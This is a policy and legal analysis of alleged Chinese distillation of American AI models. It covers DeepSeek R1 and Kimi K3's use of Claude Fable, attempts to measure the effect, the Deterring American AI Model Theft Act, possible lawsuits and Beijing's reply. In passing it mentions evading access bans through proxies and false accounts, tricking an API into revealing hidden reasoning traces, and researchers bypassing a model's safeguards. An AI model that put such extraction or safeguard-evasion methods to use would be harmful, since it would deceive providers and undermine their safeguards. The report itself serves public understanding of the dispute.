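| The companies collected billions of tokens | Fact | Account records and saved exchanges |
| They used proxies and shared subscriptions to get round restrictions | Fact | Network and payment records |
| Distillation is the "critical core" of their development | Judgement | A comparison with models trained without the data |
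| It made their development much faster and cheaper | Judgement | The same comparison, with dates and costs |
| The Chinese government likely knew | Judgement | Communications or reports to officials |

The agencies infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is central. The inference is weak because scale mainly reflects how much a company wanted the data and how cheaply it could get it. Resellers offered Claude at up to 90% off, so a company could sensibly collect far more than it needed. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, Moonshot would distil Claude even if doing so helped only a little.

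The claim that the government likely knew about the campaign does not imply that it ordered the campaign, paid for it or received the data. American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a chance of 55 to 80%, although the agencies may not have meant it so precisely. It would not be surprising if the government knew, since newspapers around the world reported the accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025.

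In July 2026, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the American accusations as lacking "any actual evidence" and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). If Beijing regards distillation as normal business, it has little reason to stop it, and the state would then be tolerating the copying. Some Chinese state bodies use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but using a finished model is different from commissioning the data that went into it.

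### Eight models that came too late for R1

According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, before most of the twelve American models existed.

| Entry on the agencies' list | Release | Could it have helped the original R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
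| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear; OpenAI sold no models under exactly these names | Perhaps, if the first means GPT-4o mini (July 2024) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

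GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1, too late to have contributed to it. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) gives GPT-5's full name, which includes the date 7 August 2025.

The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept both names for a while. It updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. That would explain some entries, but Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after even the May version of R1. The last three also came out after mid-2025, by which time DeepSeek had supposedly finished copying them.

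Someone may have merged the records of several campaigns under DeepSeek's two best-known names. Those records could still be accurate, but the list can't explain R1, the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025.

DeepSeek's list also omits OpenAI's o1. R1 is a reasoning model, unlike GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so o1 would have been the natural source. Nathan Lambert recalls in Interconnects that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking the API into revealing o1's hidden traces. If the agencies had evidence of this, they left out the most relevant model.

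### What DeepSeek reported about V3 and R1

The agencies call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data that the company acquired through distillation. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3 and does not cover R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, and stated that this excludes earlier research and experiments. Journalists and investors often treated the figure as the cost of the whole project, which DeepSeek had not claimed.

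The final run was still very cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) compares its cost with Stanford University's estimates of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

Meta published enough about Llama to explain most of the difference in cost. Both V3 and Llama were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, whereas V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion, so V3 needed about an eleventh of the calculations. The remaining difference is less than a factor of three, which lower-precision arithmetic and different assumptions about chip prices could plausibly explain. Distillation therefore isn't needed to explain why the run was cheap, though it might help explain why such a cheap model was so good.

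DeepSeek's paper on R1 contains the best evidence about how much the model owes to American ones. DeepSeek first trained V3's base model, which had not been through post-training, using only reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems. It called the resulting model R1-Zero. During this training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

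The engineers began training R1 with several thousand worked examples, known as cold-start data. After reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning, R1 reached 79.8%. R1-Zero had already gained about 55 of the 64 points of improvement without fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, uses R1-Zero to argue that distilled data gives a model a useful start while reinforcement learning produces the big gains. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models, so this view is informed but hardly neutral.

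Answers from American models could have entered R1's training data through the cold-start examples. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they made these examples by prompting models for detailed answers, reusing R1-Zero's output and having people edit the results, but they did not name the models they prompted. Mahmood, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, pointed out that DeepSeek's paper describes the use of external data. This is consistent with distillation from OpenAI but does not establish it.

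DeepSeek answered the charge when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in September 2025. The company told the journal's reviewers that R1 was not trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3's base model, the starting point for R1-Zero, was trained on web pages containing many answers from those models. But every developer that trains on recent web pages picks up such text, without using fraudulent accounts.

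One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he could not be certain DeepSeek had avoided using OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the training method probably worked without them. This is the strongest independent evidence in DeepSeek's favour, although it shows only that the company didn't need OpenAI's examples.

Another experiment in the R1 paper supports the accusers' case. DeepSeek trained two copies of the same 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba. It trained one with reinforcement learning, which scored 47.0% on AIME, and the other on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, which scored 72.6%. For a model of that size, copying a strong model worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek owned R1, but a company with access to Claude's reasoning could try the same method.

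Several Americans have claimed to have direct evidence against DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. China-US Focus quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as claiming "substantial evidence" of distillation. The timing of Microsoft's observation fits the dates of V3 and R1, but neither claim came with records outsiders could examine.

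OpenAI gave more detail in a February 2026 letter to the House Select Committee on China. It wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had evaded its restrictions through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek's staff had written code to collect answers from American models automatically. Because OpenAI described continuing activity, the letter is better evidence about DeepSeek's later models than about the original R1.

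### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable

The case against Moonshot has fewer problems with dates. On 22 July 2026, less than a week after the company announced Kimi K3, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of distilling Claude Fable to develop the model. *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (Acharya and Chiacu, 2026) quotes him as saying only "We have information". In September the three agencies added that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 for K3, but they did not give the amount or its share of K3's training data.

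Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that Moonshot must have trained "a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China's commerce ministry also pointed to the short interval.

This reply is partly wrong, because Fable was available before July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) dates its arrival to June, and Acharya and Chiacu report that the US government had it withdrawn about a month before K3 appeared. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) explains that officials imposed temporary export controls after Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards. Moonshot could therefore have collected Fable's answers in June as well.

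Even fifteen days would have been enough to collect and use a fine-tuning set. Anthropic's September figures give Moonshot an average of 250,000 exchanges a day, or 3.75 million in fifteen days. At 2,000 tokens each, that makes 7.5 billion tokens, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of what DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post puts K3's active weights at 104 billion. Training takes roughly six calculations per active weight per token, so one pass through the data would need

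6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (7.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.7 × 10²¹ calculations.

A thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would finish in just over three hours. Moonshot would still have had to choose the data and test the result, and nobody has shown that all those exchanges went to Fable. But Xian's argument rules out only the claim that K3 was built from the start on Fable's answers, which Kratsios had not made.

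Moonshot could also have used older Claude models, which the agencies list. They also list GPT-oss-20b, which is an odd choice because OpenAI published its weights in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run, change and sell the model. The licence requires anyone redistributing the model to keep certain notices, but does not forbid training a competitor on its answers. Moonshot could download the model and run it on its own chips without an OpenAI account. The agencies seem to have listed every American model they found in Moonshot's work, whether or not using it broke any terms.

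#### What the model itself shows

Moonshot has published K3's weights and technical report, so outsiders can see how much of the design is its own. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion weights that Moonshot had released the year before. A customer can't learn such a design by asking Claude questions. Moonshot claims its changes to the architecture, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2.

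Some of what K3 takes from American research is lawful and doesn't involve distillation. Raschka notes that K3's main new component, which compresses data inside the model to save calculations, also appears in Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. In *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*, Lambert traces another part of the design through earlier academic work and concludes that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly contributed but is far from the whole explanation. He and Lambert still both credit Moonshot with most of the work.

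Other people have looked for traces of Claude in K3's strengths and weaknesses. A joint British and American test found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Fable refuses many hacking tasks, so a model trained on its answers would get few good examples of hacking. But The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 is also far behind in mathematics, which Fable has no reason to refuse, so refusals can't explain both weaknesses. Moonshot may have spent less effort on these subjects.

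Users have also seen Kimi call itself Claude, as one would expect if Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers without removing the name. But Kimi could also have picked up the name from the many conversations with Claude posted online, and models from several companies have given a competitor's name when asked who they are.

Quartz (2026) reports that Kratsios, of the White House, also accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Chinese companies are not supposed to have. Both accusations could be true, but the more computing power Moonshot had, the less of K3's performance needs to be attributed to distillation.

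### Attempts to measure the effect

One way to look for distillation is to compare how models write. In 2025, researchers at Copyleaks, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, trained three classifiers to recognise the styles of different model families. They counted a match only when all three agreed, and attributed 74.2% of R1's texts to OpenAI. The same test found no match for nearly all texts from Microsoft's phi-4, even though Microsoft had openly used OpenAI models to write much of phi-4's training data. Because the test can miss a model known to have trained on OpenAI output, it is a poor guide to how much R1 did so. R1's stylistic similarity to OpenAI's models may also come from AI-written web pages in its training data.

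Controlled experiments are more informative because researchers can train the same model with and without distilled data. The results vary widely. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found the models impressive, but more careful tests showed little improvement on tasks that those answers did not cover.

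In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a strong base model from Alibaba on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. Its score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or about seven more correct answers out of 30. The base model had presumably learned most of the mathematics already, and the traces taught it to work through a problem at length.

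These experiments suggest that distillation helps most when a model already has most of the knowledge it needs and the teacher model's outputs include its reasoning. Kimi K3 probably meets the first condition. Outsiders don't know how many of Claude's reasoning traces Moonshot recovered, so they can't tell whether it meets the second.

#### The gap over time

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, compares the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The comparison appears in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to SCSP's October 2026 report.

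| Date | Approximate American lead, in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025, DeepSeek R1 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |
| July 2026, Kimi K3 against Claude Fable 5 | 5 |

Distillation alone does not easily explain when the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed. The agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024, and most of the narrowing happened before 2025. Over the next ten months, while DeepSeek and others were allegedly distilling American models in bulk, the American lead tripled.

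The theory could still be right, because Chinese developers may have used GPT-4's answers before anyone was tracking them, and the gap might have grown even more in 2025 without distillation. SCSP itself warns that convergence does not establish causation. Its figures on the campaigns come from Anthropic's February and June disclosures, so they are not an independent count.

The American frontier rose from 142 points in January 2025 to 163 with Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. At that pace, K3's five-point deficit amounts to about four months. Lambert estimates the lag at three to five months, and Mowshowitz estimates at least four, with six the most likely. When Moonshot announced K3, it conceded that users would notice a gap between K3 and both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

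Mowshowitz also cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's base model was about eight months behind. If the finished model was only four to six months behind, post-training made up two to four months. That gain is a rough upper limit on what distillation could have contributed at that stage, since Moonshot's own reinforcement learning must account for some of it. The calculation combines two people's guesses and leaves out any distilled text in the base model's data, so it could easily be wrong by several months.

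Mowshowitz found that K3's preliminary result on the same index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so there is no sudden jump that would need a special explanation, such as access to Fable. But years of distillation may have contributed to that trend, so we can't infer much from this result about distillation's total effect.

### Why the share is hard to isolate

How much each training method appears to improve a model depends on the order in which the methods are used. In the R1 experiments, reinforcement learning came first and produced most of the improvement, which left little for the worked examples to add. If the engineers had first fine-tuned the base model on a large set of good examples, that step would probably have produced much of the same gain. Either order could lead to an equally good model, so there may be no single correct figure for the percentage of R1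 or K3 that came from distillation.

The effects of talent and chips are also hard to separate from those of distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs, and argues that companies with plenty of compute make most of the important discoveries. A Chinese company with fewer chips has more reason to distil, but also more reason to design an efficient model, as DeepSeek did with V3. If its next model does well, an outsider sees only the combined result of distillation and the company's own work.

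It is hard to compare companies that distil heavily with companies that do not, because nobody knows which ones belong in the second group. The investor Kevin Xu argued in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that independent laboratories distil because they lack good data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from their parent companies' other businesses. Xu noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies, but Anthropic then accused Alibaba of the biggest campaign of all. Xu may still be right that Alibaba needs distillation less, but the earlier lack of accusations no longer supports his argument.

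Beren points out that American laboratories pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and that China has plenty of people who could do the same. Chinese companies distil American models, and one another's, because this is much cheaper. On this view, distillation saved them money and perhaps several months, but they could have built the same abilities without Claude.

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is some evidence for that. According to a comment on *Do your capabilities homework*, Microsoft aimed to train a model close to the frontier without distilling another company's model and with little AI-generated data. Beren doubts that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace from its data, since such traces are now all over the internet. Microsoft also has far more money and chips than Moonshot, so its success doesn't prove that Moonshot could have done the same on the same schedule.

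Anthropic could test whether Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers without Moonshot's help, because K3's weights are public and can be used to calculate the probability K3 assigns to any text. Anthropic could compare the answers Claude gave to accounts it attributes to Moonshot with similar answers that never left Anthropic. If K3 assigned markedly higher probability to the first set, Moonshot very likely trained on it. To estimate how much those answers helped, Anthropic or an independent laboratory could then fine-tune an open base model with and without them and publish the difference in performance.

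## The United States' response and the dispute over what counts as theft

The American government responded to distillation before anyone had measured how much it had helped Chinese companies. In April 2026 the White House promised to act against it, and a House committee approved a bill to punish it. By early December, though, Congress had not passed the bill, and the government was not known to have sanctioned any company for distillation. No American court is known to have decided whether distilling a competitor's model is illegal.

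### An export rule that never took effect

Washington first tried to control frontier models by restricting exports of their weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also required a licence to send certain model weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and some close allies.

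The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it did not cover published weights. That was a high limit. At six calculations per active weight per token, a model trained on as much text as Kimi K2 would have needed more than a trillion active weights to reach it.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation and offended friendly countries by treating them as second-tier.

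Even if the rule had been in force, it would have done little to prevent the known cases. Spies would have ignored the licence requirement, and the rule covered model weights, which API customers never receive. It would mainly have let the government decide where companies could lawfully keep and send their best models.

### What the White House promised

Michael Kratsios addressed memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments on 23 April 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the government promised to tell AI companies what it knew about distillers and their tactics, help the companies coordinate, work with them on best practices, and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. Kratsios conceded that distilled models do not fully match the originals and that authorised distillation is a legitimate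 part of the industry.

The memorandum created no offence or penalty. Uren mocked the fourth promise because it committed the government only to exploring measures, not to taking any. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes the same criticism in milder terms. It adds that Kratsios left out chips, although distillers need them to train a model on another model's answers and can rent American ones in third countries.

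The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, after amending it to put the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department.

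Under the bill, Commerce would have 180 days to work out which foreign companies had distilled closed American models and who had sold them access. It would name the distillers on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of officials would then vote on adding companies to the Entity List, Commerce's existing list of foreign organisations that can't receive controlled American goods or technology without a licence. The president could also freeze the companies' American assets and ban dealings with them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million up to 2031.

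The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The person querying the model must also have bypassed access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms of service that forbid such training. Any one of these is enough, so the bill covers more than the campaigns that prompted it.

| Hypothetical case | Would the bill cover it? | Why |
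|---|---|---|
| A Beijing laboratory trains on Claude's answers through accounts in false names | Yes | It uses false credentials, evades the ban on Chinese customers and breaks the terms |
| A Paris start-up pays for Claude under its own name and trains a competing model | Yes | Breaking the terms is enough, and any foreign company that does so is an "entity of concern" |
| A Texas start-up does the same | No | Only foreigners can be entities of concern |
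| A Shanghai company buys saved Claude conversations from a dealer | Unclear | The definition depends on how someone queried the model, and the buyer queried nothing |
| A Beijing laboratory trains on answers from GPT-oss | No | OpenAI published that model's weights |

Critics worry about the second case. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes their objection that terms of service are private contracts, which differ between companies and can change often. An AI company could widen the reach of federal sanctions by editing its own terms. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. That seems better, because it would still cover nearly everything Anthropic alleged while leaving the Paris start-up to an ordinary lawsuit.

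The critics also object to how the bill handles evidence. It lets officials infer a customer's purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of its requests. That is reasonable, but these patterns don't show who the customer is. Information about identity would come largely from the American companies, and officials could not publish a company's confidential information without its permission. Officials might therefore put a Chinese laboratory on a public list without showing it the evidence. The critics want officials to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation.

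The bill's timetable is also flawed. Officials would have to hold the Entity List vote within 210 days of the bill becoming law, but read literally, the bill limits that vote to attacks that take place after the first assessment. If that assessment takes the full 180 days, the vote would cover about a month of activity and none of the campaigns of 2026. The president could still sanction the companies responsible for those campaigns, and Commerce can already add a company to the Entity List without a new law.

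In June, Huizenga offered the same text in the U.S. House of Representatives as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would have attached it to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the bill in July, mainly along party lines, while the Senate's was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Neither H.R. 8283 nor the defence bill had become law by early December.

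Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, proposed a rival to Huizenga's bill, but neither bill had become law. In August, Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced four bills on export controls and espionage. One would require a yearly report on China's AI capabilities and its attempts to acquire intellectual property illicitly, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

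### After the September advisory

The joint advisory of September 2026 brought new accusations but no penalties. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. A week later, members of both parties proposed that the standards agency NIST write guidance on resisting distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The State Department did impose sanctions over AI trade secrets that month, but on the companies connected with Linwei Ding.

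Trade is probably the main reason for the delay. Uren cites a June Reuters report that the government had planned to list more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In September, Senate Democrats publicly pressed President Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping, during a wider argument about export controls described in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

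On 20 November, in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called for penalizing illicit extraction. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, a stronger claim than the public evidence supports. They also found that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models. This complicates the accusation of theft, because companies can lawfully sell or give away data.

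### Four claims a company could bring

A company that wanted to sue a distiller would have to rely on laws written for other purposes. The most obvious is contract law. Anthropic would have to show that a customer accepted its terms and caused it a loss by breaking them. LinkedIn had some success with this approach in 2022, when a federal judge in California found that the data company hiQ had broken its user agreement by scraping profiles and having contractors use fake accounts.

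In a distillation campaign, however, the person who accepted the terms is often a reseller. SenseTime allegedly bought its transcripts from dealers and may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. The terms may also be hard to enforce because of a 2024 ruling by another Californian judge. He dismissed claims by the social network X against the scraping company Bright Data, partly because X was using its terms to claim control over copying that copyright law leaves to others. A distiller could make a similar argument about machine-written text, though a court might decide differently if the distiller had lied to get an account. Even if Anthropic won on these points, it would still have to prove its losses, and nobody has been able to show how much a Chinese model gained from Claude.

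Copyright looks like the weakest claim. The provider would have to own the copyright in its model's answers, and text written entirely by a machine has no copyright. The large providers' terms also generally give the customer whatever rights exist in an answer.

Two rulings from 2025 suggest how a court might view the training itself. In February a federal judge in Delaware held that Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by training a competing legal search tool on its summaries of court decisions. He rejected Ross's fair use defence, largely because the products competed, and Ross appealed. In June a court in California held that Anthropic's own training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but let the authors pursue claims over pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation”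 Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

A distiller builds a direct competitor, so it resembles Ross more than Anthropic. But Ross had copied text written by human editors. If a model's answer has no human author, the distiller doesn't need a fair use defence.

Trade secret law is more useful to the provider, although a model's ordinary answers are not secret once a customer has them, and the law allows reverse engineering. The provider would have to show that the distiller obtained a real secret by improper means. Misrepresentation counts as improper means, and using an account in a false name involves misrepresentation.

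The closest precedent is a 2020 federal appeals court ruling on insurance quotes. A competitor's software had collected millions of them from Compulife's website. Anyone could look up one quote, but the court held that taking enough of them could amount to taking the secret database behind them. Anthropic could argue that millions of Claude's answers reveal the model in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because each quote was a piece of Compulife's database, whereas Claude's answers contain none of the model's weights.

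Hidden reasoning traces fit trade secret law better, because the companies work hard to keep them secret. If Anthropic can prove that Moonshot tricked Claude into repeating its hidden reasoning, that would probably be its best trade secret claim.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a police database had not exceeded his access, because he was allowed to use the database, whatever his reason. By the same logic, a paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers probably does not break this law, although doing so breaks Anthropic's rules.

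A banned customer who comes back is in a different legal position. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after a formal warning and got round a block. Anthropic describes similar conduct by Alibaba, saying that after it banned nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool. An earlier Just Security article, *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, suggests that the law on unauthorised access may fit more directly than trade secret law because of the false credentials.

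### Why a company in China is hard to reach

The American trade secret statute covers conduct abroad if someone committed an act in the United States that furthered the offence. Collecting answers from American servers would probably qualify. Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, used Motorola's trade secrets in radios it sold around the world. In 2024 an appeals court let Motorola recover damages for those worldwide sales because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows.

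Obtaining evidence and collecting damages is harder. Chinese law forbids companies from giving a foreign court data stored in China without official approval, so records showing what a laboratory trained on might never reach the court. No treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce an American judgment. China also does not extradite its citizens, so a criminal indictment would mainly stop the people named from travelling abroad.

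How much this matters depends on the company. Anthropic pointed out in its June letter that Alibaba has shares on the New York Stock Exchange and business in the United States, so a court could find assets to seize. A start-up with no American listing or business could ignore the judgment.

No American developer is publicly known to have sued any of the accused laboratories. A suit would cost little compared with the sums Anthropic says are at stake, but Anthropic would have to prove who controlled the accounts and explain how it detected them. Sanctions are easier in this respect because officials can put a company on the Entity List with only "reasonable cause to believe" that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, and they can rely on secret intelligence.

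### Is it theft?

People who call distillation theft usually combine four complaints. Only the first, deception, is much like ordinary theft. If Anthropic's account is right, Chinese companies lied about who they were to get a product that Anthropic refuses to sell them.

The second complaint is lost investment. Somebody paid for the answers used in distillation, but the payment was tiny compared with the cost of the research. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, Alibaba's 302 billion tokens would have cost about $3 million, and resellers often paid less by sharing subscriptions or collecting free credits for new accounts. However, a loss alone does not make the copying theft, because businesses constantly learn from competitors' products for the price of one copy, and the law generally allows it.

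The other two complaints are that distilled models lack safeguards and that the Chinese army may use them. Just Security cites research that found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems based on DeepSeek's models. The House committees add that anyone can remove a published model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. Both concerns are serious and may justify security measures, but they would apply equally to a model that a Chinese company had built by itself, so they have no bearing on whether the company stole anything.

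American developers are in a poor position to complain about unauthorised training. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's February disclosure by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security, which reports the remark, argues that authors can sue Anthropic in an American court, whereas Anthropic has little chance against a laboratory in Beijing, and it cites the false accounts as another difference. These differences are real, but they may not reassure an author whose work was used to train a model without permission.

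Whether distillation is called theft also has legal consequences. IAPS proposes adding a clause to Huizenga's bill under which distillers "are deemed to have engaged" in activity connected with significant theft of trade secrets. The State Department could then use the sanctions law it used against Ding's backers. Just Security would not start with that law, because it is unclear whether outputs can be trade secrets at all. Under the proposed clause, Congress would declare the connection to theft without resolving that question. If Congress wants to punish distillation, it would be more honest to define the fraud and set a penalty for it.

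### China's reply

Beijing rejects both the term "theft" and the US policy response. On 9 September 2026, the day after the joint advisory, a spokesperson for the Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral method used by developers around the world. The ministry said again, as it had in July, that American companies also distil Chinese models, and it accused Washington of trying to protect a monopoly in computing power and data.

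The spokesperson also promised unspecified "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies on this pretext. The ministry also offered professional discussions, since the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments about AI. Because the threat depends on American action and came with an offer of talks, it seems intended more to discourage sanctions than to start a new dispute.

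American laboratories do little business in China that Beijing could punish, so Just Security expects it to restrict exports of critical minerals instead, as it has done before. The United States has almost no domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths. A measure that protects Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore hurt manufacturers outside the AI industry.

The Fudan University article, published in May, makes the Chinese case more fully. It notes that two early academic models, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, were trained on the output of GPT models, and no one accused the universities of theft. It also argues that distillation can't transfer an efficient architecture, and credits DeepSeek and Alibaba with their own designs. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's published models largely support this second argument.

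Another of Fudan's examples is weaker. The article presents Composer 2, a coding model from the American company behind Cursor, as a case of Americans distilling a Chinese model. But Cursor built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published for others to use. Cursor at first failed to mention this, which was embarrassing, but it did not need false accounts to use the model. Neither Fudan nor the ministry's statement addresses the false accounts, the part of the accusation that is hardest to call normal practice.

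Fudan expects American restrictions to raise Chinese developers' costs for a while by making good synthetic data scarcer, and then to push them to innovate more on their own. This prediction is convenient for a Chinese university, but it can't be ruled out, and American critics doubted earlier chip controls for similar reasons.

### Whether the tools fit the problem

Sanctions deter a company only if it expects them to cost more than distillation is worth. If distillation saves a laboratory $100 million and it sees a 10% chance of punishment, the punishment would have to cost it more than $1 billion to deter it. Full blocking sanctions might well cost Alibaba that much, because it has American shareholders and customers, but they might have little effect on a start-up that sells mainly in China.

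Commerce put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic accused the company of distilling Claude in the summer of 2026, and the House committees report that NIST judged Zhipu's latest model the most capable at hacking of any open-weight model so far. Zhipu might have done even better without the listing, so this one case does not prove that listings have no effect. But a company already on the list has little reason to fear being listed again.

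Just Security proposes that the United States first put the laboratories on the Entity List, then ban renting American computing power to them and sanction the people and resellers involved, and finally impose full blocking sanctions. Each step would come with conditions for lifting it, so even a listed company would have a reason to stop. The plan is sensible in principle, but it depends on the laboratories believing that Washington will carry it out, and the administration gave them reason to doubt that when it shelved the listings in June.

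The later steps would also hurt Americans. The House committees investigated the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, and found that American businesses use these models widely. A company that has already downloaded a model can keep running it, but the committees note that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Blocking sanctions would make such an agreement illegal. Cloud companies would also have to screen customers for links to the listed laboratories. Just Security argues that licences and transition periods could limit the damage, and any proposal should include them from the start.

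FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, supports Huizenga's bill because it believes that China evades chip controls by distilling American models "instead of training its own". Distillers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have also trained their own base models, however. Chip controls can't realistically prevent fine-tuning on Claude's answers, because it takes so little computing, but they can slow base-model training, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

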